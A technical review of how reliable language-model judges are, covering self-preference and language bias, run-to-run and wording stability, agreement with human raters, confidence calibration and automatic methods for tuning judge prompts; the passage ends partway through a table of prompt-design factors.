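In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between two news summaries, one of which the model had written itself. The models tended to favour their own. If two models each rate their own summaries as better than the other's on average, at least one must be wrong, so this comparison can reveal bias without human ratings.

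The judges could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy after training on summaries of 500 articles. Versions that recognised their own text better also favoured it more. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they note that the correlation doesn't prove it.

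A judge might also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. A model's own writing usually has a low perplexity for that model.

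*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. For example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

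The gap of 52 points probably exaggerates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer on 88% of these pairs, so the pairs it lost were unusual, and even an impartial judge might find them harder. Wataoka and colleagues also found that most of the open-weight judges they tested favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest gap, so they couldn't test whether this preference explains its bias.

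### Separating self-preference from plain error

A judge that gets a question wrong may pick its own wrong answer over a correct one because it can't tell which is correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of being better than the correct one, and the other model's wrong answer a 35% chance, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference.

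After this correction, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained across 37,448 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's figure fell from 39.1% to 6.8 points on general instructions. GPT-4's fell from 49.2% to −17.8 points on news summaries from one of the collections Panickssery and colleagues used, meaning it favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own inferior ones. Qwen2.5-72B still showed a preference of 19.3 points on multiple-choice exam questions, but that estimate is based on only 50 questions.

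A similar problem arises when researchers test whether a judge favours its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families compare answers by models from the same families, but no judge saw an answer it had written itself. It is better to compare a judge's support for its family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers. Comparing its support for its own family with its support for other families would make a judge from a good family look biased just because that family's answers are good. In the table, support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half.

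| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other judges | Difference between judges | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The judges Qwen and Yi gave models from their own families the same extra support, although the obvious test makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi impartial. This extra support averaged 6.7 points and persisted when the researchers used human judgments to control for quality. It is enough to matter when two models are close.

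Predictability seems to explain much of this preference, but not all of it. Tokens in same-family answers were about twice as probable on average, and adding this to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own code when the comparison covered only the most predictable quarter of outputs.

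### Recent tests and the effect of labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen them. Seven gave their own sets higher scores on average, but other judges also rated several of those sets highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average preference for a judge's own sets was 0.003 points.

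The bias returned when the sets were labelled. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of another language model raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges showed the effect. Judge prompts should therefore leave out any mention of authorship. The blind result doesn't count against the predictability explanation, because every set used sentences from the same list and judges had no writing of their own to find familiar.

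Zarei and colleagues found no sign of self-preference either. When GPT-OSS-120B judged its own summaries, their win rate was within 1.5 points of their win rate with the other three judges. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and which judges appeared most biased depended on the measure used.

Self-preference therefore seems real for some judges and tasks, but much smaller than the early estimates. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. This simple precaution may not remove the problem entirely, because different families train on much of the same text.

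### Answers in different languages

A judge may also favour some languages over others. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. They gave the judges pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and told them in the prompt to ignore the language of the answers.

The researchers measured preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili would score 20 points. An impartial judge would score close to zero, because the questions are the same and only the languages of the two answers are swapped.

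Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, but M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, almost always favoured the language of the question.

Even when both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business. The gap may reflect weaker ability in those languages rather than a preference, but verdicts are still less reliable for people who use them.

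Perplexity explained only part of the preference between languages. Its correlation with the judges' choices was between −0.3 and −0.4, and knowing the language improved the prediction further, especially for Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues note that their perplexity estimates are noisy, which could make the separate effect of language look larger than it is.

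## How repeatable judgments are and how far they agree with people

Repeatability, agreement with people and correctness need separate tests. If a judge gives Summary B, in which the tourist seems to fall, a 4 on every run, its scores are perfectly repeatable but far from the experts' average of 2.7. A judge can also agree with most readers and be wrong, as when both choose the same wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem.

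### Running the same prompt again

Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times on the same prompts at temperature 0. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two runs. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output, because servers process requests in varying batches and tiny rounding differences can change which token is most probable.

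The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, was also one of the worst. It had an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges in the study (a tilt of 0.192) and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is unsurprising because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time a prompt was repeated.

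A judge's stability after the candidates are swapped is a better indicator of its quality than its stability when the same prompt is repeated. Across the 17 judges' JudgeBench results, the rank correlation with kappa is 0.89 for stability after a swap and 0.37 for stability between identical runs. Part of the first correlation is automatic, since one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports a similar pattern for 13 judges, whose inconsistency after a swap had a rank correlation of 0.80 with their error rates on LLMBar's misleading pairs and 0.89 with those on RewardBench 2.

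Judges give less consistent verdicts at higher temperatures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict for that pair. If a judge has two possible verdicts and gives the less common one 14% of the time, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

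The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median share of unusual verdicts was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. At temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Some of the variation may come from the order of the answers. Yagubyan reports randomising the order between runs, but also says that one of the two answers always came first, so the size of this effect is unclear.

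A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, a vote over three runs about 90% and a vote over eleven runs 95%. On the less stable half of the pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. But voting only identifies the judge's usual preference, so it doesn't correct a bias that affects every run.

Pointwise scores also vary between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) collected ten scores per answer from 12 judges at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. Much of this variation comes from sampling each score from the judge's probabilities, so a user who can read those probabilities can compute a mean score from them without the ten runs.

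Girrbach and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B, scoring on a five-point scale, gave the preferred answer a higher score on 50.1% of pairs and the same score as the other answer on another 42.5%. In Yagubyan's experiment, the margin of error for a single score was about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. A single 9 for one answer and a single 8 for the other are therefore weak evidence that the higher-scored answer is better.

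### Rewording the instructions

Two people who write a judge prompt for the same task will probably word it differently. To measure the effect of wording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items that people had labeled. For example, one instruction has the judge answer yes or no on whether a statement is factually correct, and its counterpart on whether the statement is accurate.

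Each judge evaluated each item twice with each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording minus its agreement across the two wordings. This subtraction keeps the judge's ordinary variation between runs from counting as sensitivity to wording.

Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges scored the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The average drop was 5.7 points for the truth of statements, 4.5 for preferences between chatbot answers and 3.4 for which of two passages was more relevant to a query. The table shows some of the judges' rates of agreement with themselves, in percent.

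| Judge | Coherence, same wording | Coherence, reworded | Truth, same wording | Truth, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 66.8 | 99.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Mistral Medium | 97.8 | 89.2 | 98.0 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2 | 84.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0 | 61.6 | 90.8 | 88.8 |

Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence score every time a prompt was repeated, but a third of its scores changed when the prompt was reworded. Rewording lowered agreement by only 5.4 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but agreement had less room to fall because the model's scores already differed on a third of identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results from the averages when agreement on identical prompts was below 90%.

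Most of the extra sensitivity on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the researchers merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect of rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most changes on the full scale were also by a single point.

The 25 judges are not fully independent, because seven come from one company and related models share much of their training. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider two points the smallest loss that matters in practice. After allowing for the dependence between judges, they could show a larger loss only for coherence and truth. They also had no independent check that the instructions in each pair call for the same judgment. If one wording sets a slightly stricter standard, a change in verdict may be correct.

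In Yagubyan's smaller test, a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan estimates that a majority over 20 runs matches the 50-run majority about 97% of the time, so chance would account for roughly one of the five changes. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the test does not isolate the effect of wording.

The software around a judge can also affect its repeatability. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A repeatability figure from single calls may therefore not hold for a judge inside a larger system.

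### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

Norman and colleagues produced about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs, using 21 judges from nine providers. MT-Bench tests agreement with people, JudgeBench tests correctness, and RewardBench tests a mix of the two. For seven of the judges, the table gives raw agreement on MT-Bench and kappa on all three benchmarks, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

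| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, κ | JudgeBench, κ | RewardBench, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
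| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Eleven of the 21 judges differed in rank by at least four places between two of the test sets. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every test set.

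Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.376 and 0.511 and a tiny difference can change a rank. Differences on JudgeBench are more informative because its kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but differ widely on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606). A user who compared them only on MT-Bench would see no reason to pay for GPT-5.4, even for marking mathematics or code.

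For these results, Norman and colleagues turned thinking mode off or minimized it where they could, to make the judges comparable and keep long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. Longer reasoning helps most on mathematics and code, so the JudgeBench ranking could be quite different with thinking mode on.

### Why kappa is so far below raw agreement

Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement on MT-Bench is 84.9%, but its kappa is 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues blame for such gaps, explains less of them than ties do. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for chance agreement, as before, the kappa formula gives a gap of:

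pₒ − κ = pₑ × (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

Even with only two equally common labels, the gap should be 15.1 percentage points, for a kappa of 0.70. The reported gap is 33.8 points.

The average gap is also larger on MT-Bench (38.6 points) than on RewardBench (about 10 points), although at the same accuracy it should be smaller. MT-Bench has three labels and RewardBench, which has no ties, has two, and chance agreement is lower with three balanced labels than with two. Lower accuracy on MT-Bench explains only part of the difference. The formula works well on RewardBench, where Gemini's raw agreement of 95.6% implies a kappa of 0.91 and the reported value is 0.898.

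Ties can produce a gap of the right size if kappa includes them and the raw figure doesn't. Suppose people call 24% of the pairs a tie, as in Soumik's MT-Bench sample, while a judge never declares one, picks each answer half the time and agrees with people on 84% of the other pairs. Then:

pₒ = 0.76 × 0.84 = 0.64

pₑ = 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.38

κ = (0.64 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.42

This is close to the study's median of 0.44. The low kappas on MT-Bench are therefore mostly to be expected when judges name a winner where people saw none. The disagreement is real but may not matter to a user who needs a winner anyway.

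The JudgeBench figures suggest that the raw percentage also leaves out pairs the judge called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa. If both percentages covered the same items, with two balanced labels, the judge with the higher percentage would also have the higher kappa. Both of Gemini's figures would make sense if it called about 5% of the pairs a tie and the percentage left them out.

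Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa next to raw agreement is still sound, provided both figures cover the same items. But kappa can also mislead when every item has the same correct label. RewardBench's standard files list the preferred answer first in every pair. If the judge sees the answers in that order, every correct label is "A" and kappa is 0 however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the answers.

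### How human disagreement limits agreement

A judge can't agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which is a kappa of about 0.44 if the three labels are equally common. The median judge has the same kappa, and the best judge has 0.511. A kappa of 0.5 is about as much agreement as two people reach on this test set.

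The human figures also set a rough ceiling on how often a judge can agree with people. If a share q of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A judge that always picks that answer agrees with a random person with probability q.

With ties left out, two people agreed on 81% of votes. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 89% of them side with the majority, so the best possible judge would agree with a single vote 89% of the time. If people are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 81% of the time (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5), and so does the best possible judge with a single vote. The highest agreement a judge could reach is therefore between 81% and 89%.

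The 21 judges' raw agreement ranges from 78.8% to 85.1%, so the stronger ones may have little room to improve. This is probably why GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on MT-Bench. The highest possible agreement would be greater on a test set that used the majority vote of several people.

Some disagreements with people may not be errors by the judge. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. But they may simply have found the explanation persuasive, and they saw no equally fluent argument for their original choice.

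*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured how consistently people judge pairs of answers when the order is swapped. Twenty graduate-level annotators compared answers to 50 questions, with a different person seeing each order. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 model judges, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs, respectively.

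The human figures combine the effect of order with ordinary differences of opinion, while Gemini's compare one judge with itself, so this doesn't show that Gemini is more reliable than a person. The human figures do show that one person's verdict is an unreliable standard for close pairs, even when that person is careful. Annotators spent an average of 7.3 minutes on each comparison in the first group and 10.4 in the second.

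Exact scores are harder to match than preferences. In *JudgeSense*, the best of the 25 judges matched the experts' rounded average coherence score on 45.2% of summaries. A judge that answered 4 every time would match on 34.8%. Many of the misses were probably close, so the judges would do better on a correlation or a weighted kappa.

### Correcting a judge's confidence with human labels

Where people disagree, a judge's confidence can be more useful than its verdict. A judge is well calibrated if people prefer the first answer in about 70% of the pairs where it gives that answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred. A user can then accept the confident verdicts and have people judge the rest.

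Good calibration on average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.8 whenever it is much longer, but people prefer it only 60% of the time. The judge may be underconfident by the same amount when the first answer is shorter. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that uses human labels to correct such errors group by group. For a group of pairs, the bias is:

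the largest value, over all confidence bands, of |average of (Y − f)|

Here f is the judge's stated probability that the first answer is better, and Y is 1 if a person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, Y − f averages 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 when the first answer is long, so the correction lowers f from 0.8 to 0.6.

Nobody has to list the groups in advance. A model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the software subtracts one list from the other and shortens the result. A second program then looks for patterns that go with consistent errors, both in these differences and in the judge's confidence. The judge stays the same and needs only one call per pair.

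The correction changes a verdict only when it moves the probability across 0.5. If it raises the first answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.60, the verdict switches from the second answer to the first. If the new probability is accurate, the new verdict is right 60% of the time and the old one 40%, so accuracy on such pairs rises by 20 percentage points.

The test used an open-weight judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on five sets of human preferences. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points, and from 63% to 69% on the largest set. Calibration error fell by a median of about 64% for groups defined by answer order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Giving the software information about these groups reduced the errors further.

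The method works best with many labelled pairs. On the largest set, with 73,900 pairs, the order error remaining after correction was 2.8%. On MT-Bench, with 709 pairs, it was 13.4%, and accuracy only matched that of the best competing method, at 81%. Each correction was trained on four-fifths of the data, so even the smallest test trained on more than 500 labelled pairs. There is little reason to expect similar gains with only 50 or 100.

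The correction also brings the judge closer to people's preferences, good or bad. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. If length alone swayed some of those people, a judge calibrated on their votes will learn to favour length too. For mathematics, code or facts, labels from checked answers are a better basis for the correction than votes.

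## Tuning a judge's prompt automatically

No single scale, layout or set of examples suits every judge, so finding a good prompt by hand takes much trial and error. Prompt optimisation uses a program to try many versions of the prompt on a labelled set and keep the one whose verdicts agree best with people's. The judge model stays the same, so the method also works for models that users can access only through a provider's interface.

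### The goal and the search loop

Let the labelled set contain N texts, x₁ … x_N, with human scores y₁ … y_N, and let f(x; p) be the score that the judge gives text x under prompt p. The program looks for the prompt with the smallest average error:

p* = argmin over p of (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; p), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the error on one text. If ℓ is the absolute difference between the two scores, the average is the mean absolute error. For preferences, ℓ can be 0 for a right choice and 1 for a wrong one. A program can also maximise a measure of agreement over the whole set, such as a rank correlation.

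A prompt is a piece of text, so ordinary calculus can't show which change would reduce the error. The program searches in a loop instead:

1. Propose one or more new prompts.
2. Run the judge with each prompt on labelled texts and compute the error.
3. Keep the best prompt or the best few.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the error stops falling.

Suppose an editor has scored four summaries for coherence. The first is clear, the second uses "she" without making clear who is meant, the third repeats a word, and the fourth tells events out of order. The judge's current prompt asks only for a coherence score from 1 to 5. Another language model looks at the judge's errors and proposes two revised prompts. Prompt 1 adds "Check whom every pronoun refers to", and Prompt 2 adds "Be strict about every lapse".

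| Summary | Editor | Current prompt | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear "she" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Repeated word | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Events out of order | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Kendall's τ | | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

If the program minimises the error, it picks Prompt 1 and starts the next round from that prompt's two remaining mistakes. If it maximises τ, it picks Prompt 2, because that prompt puts all four summaries in the editor's order. Prompt 2's scores are all one point too low, but a user could fix this by adding a point. The measure should match how the scores will be used. Correlation is enough for ranking candidates, but a rule such as "reject anything below 3" needs scores at the right level.

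A prompt can also win by luck. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of preferences with each of 20 prompts, and the program tests each prompt on 50 pairs. The standard error of each result is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 results would average about 82%. The overestimate is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same pairs, but the winning prompt still needs to be tested on labelled texts not used in the search.

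### Learning from the scores of earlier prompts

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a method in which a language model proposes new prompts based on how well earlier ones scored. The model's input lists the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, along with three examples of the task. The model must write a prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. Each round, it writes eight prompts at temperature 1, and the program scores them and updates the list.

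OPRO's main tests were on reasoning problems, not judging. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", Google's PaLM 2-L solved 71.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. With an instruction found by OPRO's search, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", it solved 80.2%.

Small changes in wording had large and unpredictable effects. "Let's solve the problem together" reached 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two earlier instructions, reached only 49.4%. Yang and colleagues generate several prompts per round partly because any one of them may fail.

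The full search can require up to 416,000 answers, because it runs for 200 rounds and scores eight prompts per round on about 260 problems. Much of that work may be unnecessary. The prompt "Let's do the math!" had already scored 78.2% on those problems in round 6, while the eventual winner scored 80.2% in round 107.

In addition to their experiment on the order of reasons and scores, Chu and colleagues tried OPRO on a judge's prompt. The judge, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, rated the coherence of SummEval summaries and wrote its reasons before each score. They compared OPRO with GRIPS, an older method that edits the existing prompt by deleting or swapping words. Both methods could change only the output instruction.

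GRIPS tuned the instruction on about 160 summaries and OPRO on about 80. The table shows the results on the remaining 90% of SummEval.

| Output instruction | Mean absolute error | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.599 | 0.439 |
| After GRIPS | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.449 |
| After OPRO | 0.780 | 0.466 | 0.328 |

GRIPS helped slightly, and its gain in r was statistically significant. Its best instruction came from three deletions and two swaps, which damaged the grammar and the JSON punctuation. Such a prompt may produce output that software can't read, so Chu and colleagues warn that careful processing is needed afterwards.

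The longer instructions that OPRO produced restated the grading policy and made the judge worse. Chu and colleagues note that, to save money, they ran fewer rounds than the original study. But OPRO had already raised the instruction's score on its tuning summaries from 51.9 to 62.2 out of 100, so more rounds on the same 80 or so summaries might only have fitted the prompt more closely to them. The tuning score also included a bonus for using a wider range of ratings, so a prompt could raise the score without reducing the error.

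The paper concludes that optimisation can help when enough labelled data is available. But it tested only one amount of data for each method, so it can't show how much is enough.

### Learning from written criticism

Other methods show the optimising model the judge's mistakes and ask for criticism. Suppose the judge gives Summary B a 4 for coherence, well above the experts' average. One round then has four steps:

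1. The program puts the judge's answer and the human score side by side.
2. A model explains how the answer should change. Here, the judge should have noticed that "he" seems to refer to the tourist.
3. The model suggests how the prompt could bring about that change, for example by telling the judge to check every pronoun.
4. The model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

Each round usually covers a small batch of errors. Some versions adopt each new prompt straight away, and others adopt it only if it does better than the old one on a separate set of labelled items.

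Researchers often call the criticism a textual gradient. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and training moves each parameter a small step the other way:

new p = p − α × ∂(error)/∂p

Here α is the step size. In the textual version, the model's suggestions replace the derivative, and rewriting replaces the subtraction. Steps 2 and 3 imitate the chain rule by going from the error to the answer, then from the answer to the prompt.

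*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this analogy holds. The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, multi-step arithmetic and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. Each search used 30 training questions in batches of three. The researchers did 30 runs of most versions that adopted every new prompt, and 5 runs of versions with a separate check.

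Replacing the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones did not significantly hurt performance on any of the three tasks, though it should have steered the prompt in the wrong direction if the criticism worked like a gradient. Leaving the correct answers out did significant harm only on Web of Lies, and only without the separate check. A hundred steps on the same 30 questions also didn't produce the overfitting that gradient training usually would.

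Asking for a new prompt in a single step also did about as well as the three-part chain of criticism, except on Web of Lies without the separate check. The experiments could have missed moderate differences, especially between versions with only five runs.

Melcer and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly produces general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep to the required format, and rarely lessons from individual questions. Asking for a better prompt without providing any data raised accuracy on science and arithmetic, but methods that used the model's answers usually did better.

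One of the best prompts for Web of Lies included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer. The correct answer is sometimes "unknown", but the claim still raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct and the model had been giving that answer too often. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking.

A judge's prompt could improve in the same way. On the SummEval sample in *JudgeSense*, a judge that always answered 4 would match the experts' rounded coherence score more than a third of the time. Telling the judge that most summaries deserve a 4 might therefore raise exact agreement without helping it tell good summaries from bad ones. Measuring correlation would reveal this, because a judge that gives every summary the same score has no correlation with anyone's scores.

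The result about wrong answers may not carry over to judging. The wrong answers in these experiments followed no rule that a prompt could state, and a capable model can often work out the right answer to a puzzle anyway. But human ratings define the standard that the judge has to learn. If the raters systematically preferred long answers, a few words in the prompt could teach the judge to do the same. Repeating the tuning with the human scores shuffled is a useful check. If the resulting prompt does as well as the original one on unseen texts, the original tuning probably found only general advice.

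Trying more prompts seems to help more than guarding against bad ones. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, checking one new prompt per round against the old one was not significantly better than adopting it unchecked, but checking five and keeping the best was.

### Keeping several prompts at once

GEPA also uses written criticism, but it keeps a population of prompts instead of a single one. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) applies five tuning methods to judges and describes how GEPA works. A model reads records of the judge's work and proposes revisions to the prompt. GEPA tests each revision on a small batch, then tests the promising ones more fully.

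GEPA selects which prompts to keep based on their results on different items as well as their average. In the example with four summaries, Prompt 1 is at least as accurate as the current prompt and Prompt 2 on every summary, so there is no reason to keep those two. But suppose another prompt has errors of 0, 2, 0 and 1 points. Its average error is 0.75, worse than Prompt 1's 0.5, but it is the only prompt that scores the summary with the repeated word correctly. GEPA would keep both this prompt and Prompt 1, because a later revision may combine their strengths.

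SIMBA, part of the DSPy software library, makes smaller changes. At each step it either adds a rule to the prompt or changes the prompt's worked examples, based on how the judge handled earlier items. If the judge overlooked the unclear "she", SIMBA could add a rule about pronouns or include that summary with its correct score as an example. It also keeps several candidate prompts and tests them repeatedly on small batches.

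### Changing only the rubric or the examples

A search can change only the scoring criteria, or rubric, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. AutoCalibrate, one of the earlier methods designed for judges, drafts and refines the rubric from human labels. Kleinkop and colleagues' version gives a strong model the current rubric and a limited number of labelled cases. The model writes six rubrics from scratch and six revisions of the current one. The program tests all twelve and the current rubric on the same small batch and keeps the best. The task description and output format never change, so this method can't damage them.

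Another option is to keep the instructions and search for a good set of worked examples. There are more than two million ways to choose 5 examples from 50, so the program can't test them all. Simulated annealing starts with one set and adds, removes or replaces one example at a time. It always accepts an improvement, and in the standard version it accepts a change that raises the error by d with probability

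exp(−d/T)

where T falls as the search goes on. A change that raises the error by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 0.1, but less than 1% when T is 0.02. Early on, the search can therefore leave a set that no single change would improve, even if a much better set exists elsewhere.

A tree-structured Parzen estimator divides all the sets it has tried into a better and a worse group, models each group separately, and then tries sets that would be likely in the better group and unlikely in the worse one.

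Kleinkop and colleagues compared 23 configurations of these five methods, including some that ran two methods in sequence. The judges, GPT-5.4-nano and the open-weight Gemma 4, rated shop chatbots' replies for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The program updated the prompt up to six times as the judge worked through 500 replies that people had scored.

For GPT-5.4-nano, SIMBA followed by rubric rewriting had the lowest mean absolute error, about 0.48 on a five-point scale. For Gemma 4, a medium-sized SIMBA search reached an error of 0.50 with 18.7 million tokens, and a larger one used 26.3 million but did no better. Only the small and medium versions of rubric rewriting were efficient for both judges, meaning that no other configuration had a lower error with the same number of tokens or fewer. Each configuration was run only three times, so small differences in error mean little, but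 the results don't support the idea that a bigger search is always better.

### Searching over the whole design of the prompt

The methods so far mostly change the wording, the rubric or the examples. HPSS, by Wen and colleagues, chooses between complete designs for a judge's prompt. It combines eight factors:

| Factor | Choices |
|---|---|
| Scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50 or 1–100 |
| Worked examples | 0, 3, 5 or 10 |
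| Criteria | None, written by people or written by the judge |
| Reference answer | None, written by the judge beforehand or written by the judge while rating |
| Explanation | None, before the score or after it |
| Evaluation steps | None or written by the judge |
| Questions about the particular item | None or written by the judge |
| Order of task, rules and input | All six possible orders |

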